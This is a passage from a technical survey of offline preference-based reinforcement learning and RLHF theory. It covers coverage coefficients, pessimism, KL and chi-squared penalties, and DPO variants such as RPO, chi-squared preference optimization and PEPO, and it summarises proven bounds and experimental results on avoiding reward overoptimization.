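They also proved that good per-step coverage does not guarantee a good result, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. Their simplest case has one state and two actions, left and right, and only the last two steps matter. Either left gives a reward of 1 at each of these steps and right gives 0, or the reverse.

| Last two actions | Reward if left is good | Reward if right is good | In the data |
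|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 2 | 0 | no |
| left, right | 1 | 1 | yes |
| right, left | 1 | 1 | yes |
| right, right | 0 | 2 | no |

If the two recorded sequences are equally common, each action makes up half of the data at each step, so the per-step coefficient is 2. But the recorded sequences have the same total reward in both cases, so raters choose between them at random, and no number of comparisons can show which action is good. Any policy's losses in the two cases add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them. If the reward at each step were visible, one trajectory would be enough to identify the good action.

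A second lower bound shows that when the reward can be any function of the trajectory, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the per-trajectory coefficient C. In its hard case, a single trajectory, which may be good or bad, makes up a fraction 1/C of the data. Any method then needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to limit the loss to ε. With C equal to a million and ε = 0.1, that is about 100 million, ignoring constants. FREEHAND's guarantee has the same dependence on C and ε, so it is close to the best possible in this respect.

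Jia and colleagues later showed that the bound on the loss need not grow exponentially with H if the reward is a sum over steps and the data come from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. The bound then depends on the per-step coefficient C multiplied by a power of H. With C = 2 and H = 20, H³C is 16,000, compared with about a million for C^H, although the constants differ.

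They argue that if a fitted reward gives accurate trajectory totals under such a policy, its total error up to any frequently visited state must be almost constant. Under the policy, what happens before a given state is independent of what happens after it. If the early error varied, later errors in the opposite direction could not consistently cancel it, and the totals would be wrong too.

The example with left and right violates the second condition. Its data always contain one of each action, so the second action depends on the first. If the policy depended only on the current state, the two actions would be drawn independently and would sometimes be left-left or right-right. Comparing those two sequences would reveal the answer.

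This result does not help much with language models trained one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For these models, the state is the entire text so far, so the last state contains the whole response, and per-step coverage amounts to per-trajectory coverage. Useful guarantees for long texts therefore have to come from restricting the reward function, which can make C(π) far smaller than a ratio of probabilities.

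### Unknown transitions and comparisons of single actions

The version of FREEHAND described so far requires known transitions, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. For a language model they are known, because each step just adds a token to the text. For a robot or a patient, the algorithm has to estimate them from the recorded trajectories.

Zhan and colleagues handle this by fitting a transition model and keeping every alternative whose likelihood is within a second slack. The policy must then do well under the worst combination of reward function and transition model. This adds a separate term to the bound:

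c · H · r_max · C_P · √(log(H𝒩_P/δ) / n),

where r_max is the largest possible reward, 𝒩_P measures the size of the class of transition models, and C_P is the coverage coefficient for transitions. C_P is never more than a per-step ratio, because the data show every transition directly. But this term does not vanish when the target is the baseline, so the learned policy can now be slightly worse than the baseline.

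In another variant, raters compare two actions in the same state. The model assumes that they judge each action by the total reward that would follow if every later action were optimal. This is a much harder judgment than comparing two finished trajectories, but it makes learning easier. Coverage is again per step, and κ depends on how much one action can affect the total reward rather than on the total reward itself. The total reward can grow with H, so a κ that depended on it could grow exponentially.

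This variant fits the advantage of each action and greedily picks the highest. Instead of pessimism, it relies on a margin assumption, which limits how often the best action is only slightly better than another. The probability that the gap between them is positive but smaller than α must be at most (α/α₀)^m, where α₀ and m describe the problem. The loss then shrinks as n^(−m/(m+2)). This rate is the usual 1/√n when m = 2, and 1/n if the gap never falls below a fixed size.

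As in Chen and Tan's method, doing without pessimism requires data with broader coverage. The comparisons must cover the states that the best policy visits and include both good and bad actions in those states. Whoever collects the data can make sure both kinds of action appear by choosing which actions to show. But the bound also grows in proportion to the number of actions, which for a language model is the size of its vocabulary.

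### Making the max-min step computable

Nobody can run FREEHAND exactly on neural networks, because its third step must find, for every candidate policy, the worst reward function within a set defined by a likelihood constraint. When the transitions are unknown, it must also search over transition models.

Zhan and colleagues suggest replacing the constraint with a penalty, a standard technique known as Lagrangian relaxation. The objective becomes

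max over π, min over r: V(π, r) − V(b, r) − w · (log-likelihood of the comparisons under r),

where the weight w replaces the slack. Training alternates between two kinds of update. One changes the reward function so that it scores the policy's trajectories lower and the baseline's higher, while still fitting the comparisons. The other changes the policy to earn more under the new reward function. They did not test this version experimentally.

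Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that the guarantee is lost if the weight is simply left out. Their method, APPO, uses a different penalty. It first fits r̂ in the usual way. It then penalises a candidate r by λ times the average size of

[r(τ) − r(τ′)] − [r̂(τ) − r̂(τ′)]

over pairs of recorded trajectories, which do not need labels. They proved a bound that requires about as many comparisons as FREEHAND. The price is a greater need for unlabelled trajectories: halving the allowed loss multiplies their number by 16 instead of 4. The theorem also requires λ to exceed the per-trajectory coefficient, which is unknown in practice. In their experiments, Kang and Oh used the equivalent of λ = 33.

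APPO was tested on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons each, labeled using the true reward. It had the highest success rate among five methods in 8 of the 16 cases. On one task, pressing a button behind a wall, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while no other method that learned from comparisons exceeded 15%. On a sweeping task with 500 comparisons, it succeeded 27% of the time, against 87% for a simpler method that treats the fitted reward as exact. APPO's average rank was 2.1 and the simpler method's was 2.3, so pessimism about the reward brought little overall advantage. The simpler method also includes some caution, because its offline algorithm already avoids relying on actions absent from the data.

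Another approach limits how freely the policy can combine pieces of different trajectories. Offline algorithms often benefit from such stitching, but it is risky when the rewards are estimates. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small network of states in which one step has a true reward of 2 but an estimated reward of 3. The error makes a stitched path look better than the best recorded path, although it is worse. The data cover each step of the stitched path but not the trajectory as a whole.

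Tu and colleagues' method, DTR, begins by imitating recorded trajectories with high estimated total reward. As training proceeds, it gradually gives more weight to a value function, which allows some stitching. On nine datasets of simulated walking and running, with comparisons from human raters, DTR's average score was 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method. Imitation without the value function scored 67.5, so staying with recorded trajectories can also be too cautious. On a harder set of robot-hand tasks, DTR scored 49.1 and a standard offline method scored 38.1. Tu and colleagues also extend FREEHAND's bound, but their theorem is about a procedure that optimises against the worst reward function in a confidence set, which DTR does not do.

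### Which comparisons to collect next

If raters are still available, new comparisons can improve coverage of the choices that are still uncertain. In the example with A, B and C, the data already show that A is better than B, so another 400 comparisons between them would be almost useless. It is still unclear whether C is better than A. If C's true advantage over A is the estimated 0.693, about 50 direct comparisons between the two would typically bring the lower bound on that advantage above zero, computed from a 95% confidence set as before.

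*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for tasks with many steps. The method starts with recorded trajectories that have no rewards. It can collect comparisons from raters but cannot act in the real environment. An earlier method, OPRL, has raters compare pairs of recorded trajectories, selecting either random pairs or the pair on which the current reward models disagree most. This improves the reward model in general, but some comparisons involve trajectories that no good policy would follow.

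The paper's own method, Sim-OPRL, learns a transition model from the recorded trajectories and uses it to simulate new ones. It finds the policies that would be best under at least one plausible reward function, picks the two whose simulated trajectories have the most uncertain comparison, and shows those trajectories to a rater. This is optimistic about rewards, because any policy that might be best is worth testing. It is pessimistic about transitions, because simulations are unreliable in states that the data rarely cover. When the method chooses its final policy, it is pessimistic about both rewards and transitions.

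The bound for OPRL multiplies the reward error by a coverage coefficient, which can be very large for whole trajectories. The bound for Sim-OPRL doesn't have this reward coefficient, because the comparisons are about the relevant policies. It still has the coefficient for transitions, because new comparisons provide no information about transitions.

Pace and colleagues counted how many comparisons each method needed to come within 20 points of the best policy, on a scale of 100.

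| Environment | OPRL, most uncertain pairs | Sim-OPRL | Access to the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small test problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The method in the last column shows raters trajectories from the real environment, and its lead is largest for sepsis treatment. Errors in the transition model account for part of the allowed loss, so the number of comparisons Sim-OPRL needs grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the allowed loss and ε_T is the part due to transitions. If ε_T is half of ε, Sim-OPRL needs four times as many comparisons as with a perfect transition model.

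In the small test problem, fewer comparisons were enough when the recorded trajectories came from a nearly optimal policy. A fully optimal policy was an exception, because its trajectories were too similar for the reward model to learn much from comparing them. Good coverage therefore requires trajectories that show good behaviour but also differ from one another.

Expert demonstrations can also reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses them to build a confidence set of policies that contains the expert's policy with high probability. The set's radius shrinks as 1/√n, where n is now the number of demonstrations. A smaller set leaves fewer policies for later comparisons to distinguish.

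## Is pessimism needed if the policy is kept close to its starting point?

The guarantees so far are for policies that maximise reward alone. The KL penalty in RLHF keeps the policy near the reference policy, which often generates the responses that raters compare. The penalty might therefore protect against sparse data without lower bounds.

### The case for relying on the penalty

The best policy under the penalty is again the reference policy reweighted by exp(r(x, y)/β), then normalized by the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the reference policy's responses. If the rewards for a prompt span a range R, the reweighting can therefore multiply or divide a response's probability by at most exp(R/β). With R = 1, this limit is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

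The same limit applies to the greedy policy, which uses the estimated reward in the formula, as long as the estimates also span at most R. The greedy rule needs data that cover every policy training might return. The KL penalty restricts these to policies that data from the reference policy cover up to the factor exp(R/β).

In the earlier example with direct samples of reward, the estimates were 0.70 for A (1,000 samples), 0.60 for B (500 samples) and 0.90 for C (4 samples). If the reference policy picks the options in proportion to these sample counts, it picks C 0.3% of the time. The greedy policy also picks C about 0.3% of the time at β = 1, and 2.4% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.02, the penalty has almost no effect, and the greedy policy picks C 99% of the time.

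### Why fewer samples can be enough

A penalty also changes how quickly the loss shrinks as data accumulate. The loss is now how far the policy falls short of the best policy on the penalised objective.

Without a penalty, a small error in the estimated rewards can switch the choice from one response to another, and the loss can be as large as the error. The error shrinks as 1/√n, so limiting the loss to ε takes about 1/ε² samples. With a penalty, a small error only shifts the probabilities slightly. The objective is flat at its maximum, so the loss is proportional to the square of the shift. For two equally likely responses with equal true rewards, an error of e in their estimated difference causes a loss of about e²/(8β). At β = 1, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of 0.00125, and halving the error quarters the loss. The squared error shrinks as 1/n, so about 1/ε samples are enough, which researchers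 call a fast rate.

However, the penalised optimum is a less ambitious target. If the reference policy is equally likely to choose either of two responses, one with a reward of 1 and the other 0, the best penalised policy picks the better one only 73% of the time at β = 1, but more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.1. A fast rate means that learning reaches the penalised optimum quickly, but that optimum may be little better than the reference policy.

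### What the greedy guarantee costs

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that greedy estimation achieves the fast rate from comparisons. Their offline method fits the reward by maximum likelihood and puts the estimate straight into the reweighting formula. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of comparisons is at least

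(6/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · C · log(𝒩/δ) / ε.

Here 𝒩 is the number of candidate reward functions, and C measures how well the recorded pairs cover pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. C is 1 if the two kinds of pairs have the same distribution.

The exponential factor comes from a change of policy in the proof. Fitting the comparisons makes the squared error small on the recorded pairs, but the loss depends on that error under policies between the greedy policy and the best one. Replacing those policies with the reference policy multiplies the bound by the largest possible ratio of probabilities. The first two factors together are about 120 at β = 1 and about 79 billion at β = 0.1. Rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale can also span much more than 1. Li and colleagues measured differences of up to about 5.1, which makes exp(R/β) about 164 at β = 1.

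These figures come from an upper bound, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations do not resolve this, because they test only online learning, with six responses and β = 1. In those simulations, greedy estimation performed about as well as methods that add an exploration bonus, though its cumulative loss was slightly higher.

### What pessimism adds

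Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, used pessimism to remove the separate exponential factor. Their method fits the reward, subtracts a margin from each response's estimated reward and puts the result into the reweighting formula. It needs a number of samples proportional to D²/(βε), where D² measures how well the data cover the best penalised policy alone.

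The proof first bounds the loss by 1/β times the average squared reward error under some policy between the best one and the learned one. With a greedy estimate, this intermediate policy gives extra probability to overestimated responses, which may have little data. If every error is an underestimate, moving towards the learned policy takes probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is then at most what it is under the best policy, so the data need to cover only the best policy well.

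Small values of β can still be harmful. The best policy can give a response up to exp(1/β) times its reference probability, so coverage can be exponentially bad if the reference policy rarely gives good responses. Zhao and colleagues also proved that on some problems every method needs a number of samples proportional to the largest such ratio. Pessimism helps because its bound depends on the actual coverage of the best policy instead of the worst possible coverage. If A is the best option in the example above, its ratio is at most 1.5 for any β.

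The main analysis assumes observed rewards, and an extension to comparisons uses a slightly different coverage coefficient. The same paper shows that some other penalties, including the chi-squared penalty discussed in the next section, give a fast rate without pessimism.

For bandits with observed rewards, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settled the rate up to logarithmic factors. With K combinations of prompt and response and a largest ratio of C, a pessimistic method needs about

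KC / (ε · max(ε, β))

samples, and no method can do substantially better in the worst case. For an allowed loss of 0.01, this is 1,000 · KC at β = 0.1, compared with 10,000 · KC without a penalty. Once β falls below ε, the penalty is too weak to help and the usual 1/ε² rate returns.

Some methods use the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which mainly penalises a policy for neglecting responses that the reference policy gives. The argument for greedy estimation does not apply here, because no limit like exp(R/β) exists on the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. At β = 0.1, a response with a reward of 1 gets more than 90% of the probability if all the others have a reward of 0, however rare it is under the reference policy. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) nevertheless used pessimism to prove a fast rate in *Fast Rates for Offline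 Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*. Here too, the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

In tasks with many steps, the disadvantage of omitting pessimism can grow much faster. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies Q-learning, which updates its value estimates one transition at a time. Without pessimism, the paper's bound contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β) for H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, which is about 10 trillion for five steps and β = 1. Adding pessimism removes this factor.

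The table compares these guarantees, leaving out constants, logarithms and the size of the reward function class. In the last two rows, K is the number of state-action pairs.

| Result | Feedback | Pessimism | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Comparisons | No | exp(2/β) / (βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues, usual KL | Observed rewards, extended to comparisons | Yes | D² / (βε) |
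| Ji and colleagues | Observed rewards | Yes | KC / (ε · max(ε, β)) |
| Zhao and colleagues, forward KL | Observed rewards | Yes | KC² / (βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Observed rewards | No | exp(H(H + 1)/β) · H⁸KC / (βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Observed rewards | Yes | H⁷KC / (βε) |

### A problem on which the greedy policy fails

*Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026) gives a case in which greedy estimation does badly, with observed rewards and data from the reference policy. A large upper bound alone would not prove that it does badly.

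The problem has a single decision. Half the time, the reference policy takes a main action that succeeds with probability 3/4. Otherwise, it chooses uniformly among many rare actions, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2. The number of rare actions grows with the dataset, so most appear once or not at all. As in the earlier example from Rashidinejad and colleagues, the greedy policy favours rare actions that appear once and happen to succeed.

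Liu proved that the greedy policy loses at least 9% of the range of values if β is small enough, however large the dataset. The theorem requires β to be at most about 1/35 of that range, and smaller still for very large datasets. The data cover the best policy well, and the pessimistic method's loss tends to zero as the dataset grows.

A calculation shows how the failure develops as β falls. Success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the dataset is large, with as many rare actions as recorded decisions. The greedy policy assigns a score of 0 to actions absent from the dataset, and the pessimistic policy assigns 0 to all rare actions.

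| β | Greedy probability of rare actions with a perfect record | Greedy loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 68% | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | over 99% | 0.29 | under 0.001 |

This failure is consistent with the guarantee for greedy estimation, because when β is 1/35 of the range R, exp(R/β) exceeds 10¹⁵ and the guarantee would require far more data than the problem provides. Liu's theorem does not establish whether the same failure occurs with comparisons.

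The rest of Liu's paper concerns tasks in which chance affects the next state. Chance plays no such part when a language model writes text, so the limit exp(R/β) holds for the whole response. With random transitions, the ratio for a whole path can grow without limit. Liu proved that an event with probability p under the best policy still has probability at least

exp(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

under the reference policy, where H is now the effective number of steps. At β = 6H, an event that happens 1% of the time under the best policy happens at least 0.006% of the time under the reference policy. For β of at least 1.4H, this is enough for a pessimistic method to learn without any further assumption about coverage.

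Pessimism does not always help. In a simulation with β = 8H, the greedy policy lost less than either of two pessimistic versions. Liu does not know whether pessimism is ever needed at large β.

### Why prefer pessimism if every rule can fail?

Problems also exist on which pessimism does badly, so one example can't decide between the rules. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, compared them for bandits with observed rewards and no KL penalty. Each rule picks the option with the highest value of

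sample average + α/√N,

where N is the number of samples of that option. A negative α gives a pessimistic rule, zero gives the greedy rule and a positive α gives an optimistic one.

For fixed sample counts, all three are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no other rule has a substantially smaller worst-case loss. The least-sampled option determines the worst case. In the example with A, B and C, the pessimistic rule does badly if C is excellent and the optimistic rule does badly if C is poor. Xiao and colleagues also proved that no rule comes close to the best possible result on every problem. Their proof uses two mirror-image problems, and any rule that does very well on one does far worse than necessary on the other.

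The case for pessimism therefore depends on which problems matter. Xiao and colleagues compared each rule's loss with how hard it is to estimate the best option's value when already told which option is best. By this standard, the pessimistic rule is always within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, while the greedy and optimistic rules can be worse by any factor. This fits the earlier limit on the pessimistic rule's loss, which depends only on the best option's margin.

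Suppose there are ten options, and a random five have many samples while the other five have one each. The pessimistic rule has a better guarantee than the optimistic rule for at least 251 of the 252 ways to choose the five well-sampled options. The optimistic rule has the advantage only if those five are the worst options. In simulations, the pessimistic rule performed best on a growing share of problems as the number of options increased. With only two options, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each performed best on half the problems.

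This supports pessimism for a reference policy that already gives good responses fairly often, but not for one whose good responses are very rare.

### When a small KL divergence is no protection

The fast-rate guarantees assume that rewards stay within a fixed range, but a reward model's scores may be unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than any exponential. If the score is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target score and any positive KL limit, some policy has an average score above the target and a KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

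They construct such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a threshold t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average score. Suppose that a fraction t⁻³ of the reference policy's responses score above t, and that c is 10. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 for t = 1,000,000. At the larger threshold, the policy gives an extreme response once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. The true reward hardly changes unless it is also heavy-tailed. With the thinner tail exp(−t), the same gain in score would require a divergence of about 10 at either threshold.

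For a heavy-tailed score, the reweighting formula is undefined because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues proved only that the harmful policies exist, so training may not find them.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero, provided it has no upper bound. But independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only responses of near-average quality have errors. Selecting for extremely high scores then returns mostly near-average responses with large errors.

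Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. Its scores on random tokens were harder to interpret. An adversarial search found a text that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced that text 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model. The search covered only a small part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse ones. Since the scores looked light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on the true reward.

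Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the heavy-tailed failure. A valid lower bound also prevents it, because a policy with a high average lower bound must also have a high true reward. But the bound would have to hold for the extreme responses, for which raters have provided the least evidence.

### Which conditions favour which side

A KL penalty can be enough without pessimism when its coefficient β is not much smaller than the range of rewards, the reference policy generated the data, and the estimated rewards are bounded. When β equals the range, the greedy policy can change any response's probability by a factor of at most 2.7, so computing lower bounds may not be worth the effort. However, the policy can then improve only modestly on its starting point.

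If the reference policy often gives good responses but also gives many different responses that raters have seldom seen, pessimism becomes more valuable as the KL coefficient β falls. A few ratings that are too high by chance can then determine which responses the greedy policy gives, while the pessimistic policy needs good data only about good responses. Researchers can also combine pessimism with a KL penalty, and a later section reports how small KL penalties work with ensembles.

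## How can training be pessimistic without measuring uncertainty?

When the KL penalty is weak, a greedy policy can still exploit overestimated rewards. Searching a neural network's confidence set for the worst reward function is intractable, so several methods build pessimism into the training objective instead. Most of them modify direct preference optimization (DPO).

### DPO treats the implied reward as exact

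DPO, which dates from 2023, avoids a separate reward model by inverting the reweighting formula from the previous section. If π is the best policy for a reward r under a KL penalty, then

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x),

where Z(x) is the normalising constant for the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share Z(x), so it cancels from the difference in their rewards. The Bradley–Terry probability that a beats b then depends only on the policy:

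σ(β log(π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x)) − β log(π(b|x) / π_ref(b|x))).

DPO chooses the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. This is the greedy policy for the fitted reward, and it does not account for how many comparisons support each estimate. In the earlier example, A beat B in 240 of 400 comparisons and C beat B in 3 of 4. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that picks each response equally often, DPO gives C a probability of 99.9%.

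### An adversarial reward becomes an imitation loss

Zhan and colleagues suggested training against a reward function that lowers the policy's score while still fitting the comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, add a KL penalty to this objective:

max over π, min over r: η · [V(π, r) − V(b, r) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

Here V(π, r) is the policy's average reward under r, b is the baseline, and L(r) is the usual loss for fitting a reward to comparisons. The weight η sets how far the adversary can depart from the best fit. Three steps turn this objective into a loss for the policy alone.

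1. **Swap the order**, so that the minimum over r comes first and the maximum over π second.

2. **Solve for the policy.** For a fixed r, the best policy is the reweighted reference policy, and its penalised reward is the average of β log Z(x).

3. **Write the reward in terms of the policy.** When DPO's formula for r replaces r in V(b, r), the terms with Z(x) cancel. Apart from a constant, what remains to be minimised is

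   ηβ · E_b[−log π(y|x)] + L_DPO(π).

The first term is the loss for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, here those from the baseline. The second term is DPO's loss. Liu and colleagues call the method Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO) and use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline.

Probabilities add up to one, so imitating these responses leaves less probability for responses that raters never saw. In the paper's example, raters preferred response a to b and never compared c with either. DPO's loss is lowest whenever b has probability zero, even if c gets half of the probability. With the imitation loss added, the combined loss is lowest when a has all the probability.

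In the example with A, B and C, the preferred response is A 240 times, B 161 times and C 3 times. At η = 0.1, the imitation loss reduces C's probability from 99.9% to about 3% and gives A about 91%. At η = 0.005, the value in the paper's experiments, C's probability is still about a third.

RPO therefore needs no explicit confidence set, but its guarantee depends on a suitable η and on a baseline that the data cover. If η and β both shrink as 1/√n, so does the loss against any target policy, which also grows with the square of FREEHAND's coverage coefficient. Swapping the order in step 1 also requires the class of reward functions to be convex or nearly convex. Linear rewards meet this condition, but neural networks generally do not.

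Liu and colleagues trained two language models of about 7 billion parameters with each method. On 150 held-out prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred RPO's responses to DPO's 56% and 54% of the time. The standard error is roughly 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from chance. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a model's answers beat GPT-4's. After a correction for length, the win rates were 23.3% for RPO and 21.2% for DPO with the first model, and 15.5% and 15.4% with the second. The probability of the preferred responses also fell less during RPO training than during DPO training, as one would expect, because RPO's loss directly rewards a higher probability for those responses.

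Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, also optimises against an adversarial reward, but with a weighted entropy term in place of the KL penalty. Its performance guarantee is relative to the best policy that the data cover, and it holds for general function classes. The method is combined with dynamic labels to address the reverse problem, in which good responses lose a few comparisons by chance. Dynamic labels gradually adjust the preference labels so that untrustworthy comparisons stop influencing training. The combination scored up to 13.0 percentage points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0.

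Other methods keep explicit reward models. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2025) trains the policy to match a family of reward models, which made the policy more robust to shifts in the preference data. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model itself to be pessimistic. Training on this model's scores did not require a KL penalty, and it found good policies that the penalty would have excluded for being far from the reference policy.

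### A penalty that grows as fast as the possible error

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, proved that without convexity, DPO with an imitation loss can fail even if the data cover a good policy. They change the penalty instead, replacing most of the KL penalty's work with the chi-squared divergence. Up to scaling and a constant, this divergence is

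C(π) = E_π[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

the average ratio of the policy's probabilities to the reference policy's.

This quantity limits how far a reward model's errors can mislead. Suppose the reference policy generated the compared responses, and let ε² be the mean squared error of the estimated reward differences between them. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under another policy π is at most √C(π) · ε. For any β, this is at most

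β · C(π) + ε²/(4β).

The policy's true advantage over the reference policy is therefore at least its estimated advantage minus these two terms. The second term is the same for every policy, so maximising the estimated reward minus β · C(π) also maximises a lower bound on the true reward, without computing an uncertainty for each response.

The KL divergence grows too slowly to provide this bound. For a policy that always gives one response, C(π) is 1 divided by that response's reference probability, and the KL divergence is the logarithm of C(π). If that probability is one in a million, the error can be 1,000 times ε, while the KL divergence is only 13.8.

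The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization, needs only a small change to DPO. With z for the ratio π/π_ref, it replaces the link function log z in DPO's loss with

z + log z.

The new term z comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the logarithm comes from a KL penalty. The method keeps the KL penalty because a chi-squared penalty alone can set some probabilities to zero, and the reward then cannot be recovered from the policy. The method also clips very large differences in implied reward.

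With rewards between 0 and R, the best policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000. In the earlier example with direct samples of reward, the greedy policy with a KL penalty picked the poorly sampled option C 99% of the time at β = 0.02. With the combined penalty, the policy picks C 2.5% of the time and A 96%.

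Huang and colleagues proved that, with the best choice of β, the loss against a target policy π* is at most a constant times

V · exp(2R) · √(C(π*) · log(|Π|/δ) / n),

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and V limits the differences in implied reward. The data need to cover only the target policy. The candidates must include the best policy under the combined penalty, but they need not form a convex class. If C(π*) is unknown, a choice of β that does not depend on it still gives a guarantee, with C(π*) in place of its square root.

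This guarantee relies on the assumption that the reference policy generated the compared responses, rather than on a confidence set. A high ratio indicates that the data are sparse only if this assumption holds.

One of the paper's constructions shows how DPO can fail even when this assumption holds. The reference policy gives a safe response with reward 1/2 half of the time. Two other responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, each have probability 1/(2n), so the dataset often contains neither and can't be used to tell which is better. If the fitted reward ranks these two in the wrong order, DPO with a small β gives the reward-0 response a large share of the probability, while the chi-squared method gives it at most about 1/(βn). A larger β would prevent the failure here, but DPO fails at every β in a more elaborate version of the problem.

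The experiment used the Reddit summarisation task and a model with 1 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against a common baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

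In the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. The chi-squared method is much less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but its best result is hardly better than DPO's. It also lost more than 8 percentage points between the second and fourth passes at β = 0.05, so some overoptimization remains.

### When other models wrote the responses

Public preference datasets often violate the assumption about the reference policy. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not available. A response can then be rare under the reference policy but common in the data, or the reverse.

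Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, introduce PEPO, which uses agreement between policies instead. PEPO splits the comparisons into L separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly more cautious version of DPO's loss. It then adjusts the policies' probabilities to a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and normalises the results, so a response gets a high probability only if every policy gives it one.

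Suppose L = 2, and one half of the data contains two of C's wins while the other contains its third win and its loss. The policy trained on the second half then has no evidence that C is better than B, so the combined policy does not favour C over B. A keeps its advantage because it has about 120 wins in 200 comparisons in each half.

Normalising over all possible texts is impossible, so PEPO uses rejection sampling. It draws a response from one of the policies and computes the lowest probability that any policy assigns to that response. It then accepts the response with a probability equal to this minimum divided by the probability under the policy it was drawn from. Sampling takes more attempts when the policies disagree more. A faster approximation combines the policies one token at a time.

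The guarantee requires the data to cover only the target policy, and it doesn't require knowing how the responses were generated. However, it applies only to the tabular case, where each prompt and response is a separate entry and nothing is learned from similar ones. The number of comparisons required grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and text has an extremely large number of possible responses. The guarantee relies on training enough separate policies that at least one is likely to underestimate each response, instead of using a confidence set. For one prompt with three responses and 95% confidence, the theorem requires 19 policies.

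In the experiments, two or three policies were enough to prevent the decline that DPO showed with further training. Barla and colleagues measured how often each trained model beat its starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, using the best point in training for each method.

| Starting model | PEPO | Chi-squared method | DPO with imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
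| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

These models were trained on UltraFeedback, so the assumptions of the two competing methods did not hold. Increasing L further made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each policy then learned from less data. PEPO also produces a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so it is unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training.

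### Pessimism about preferences

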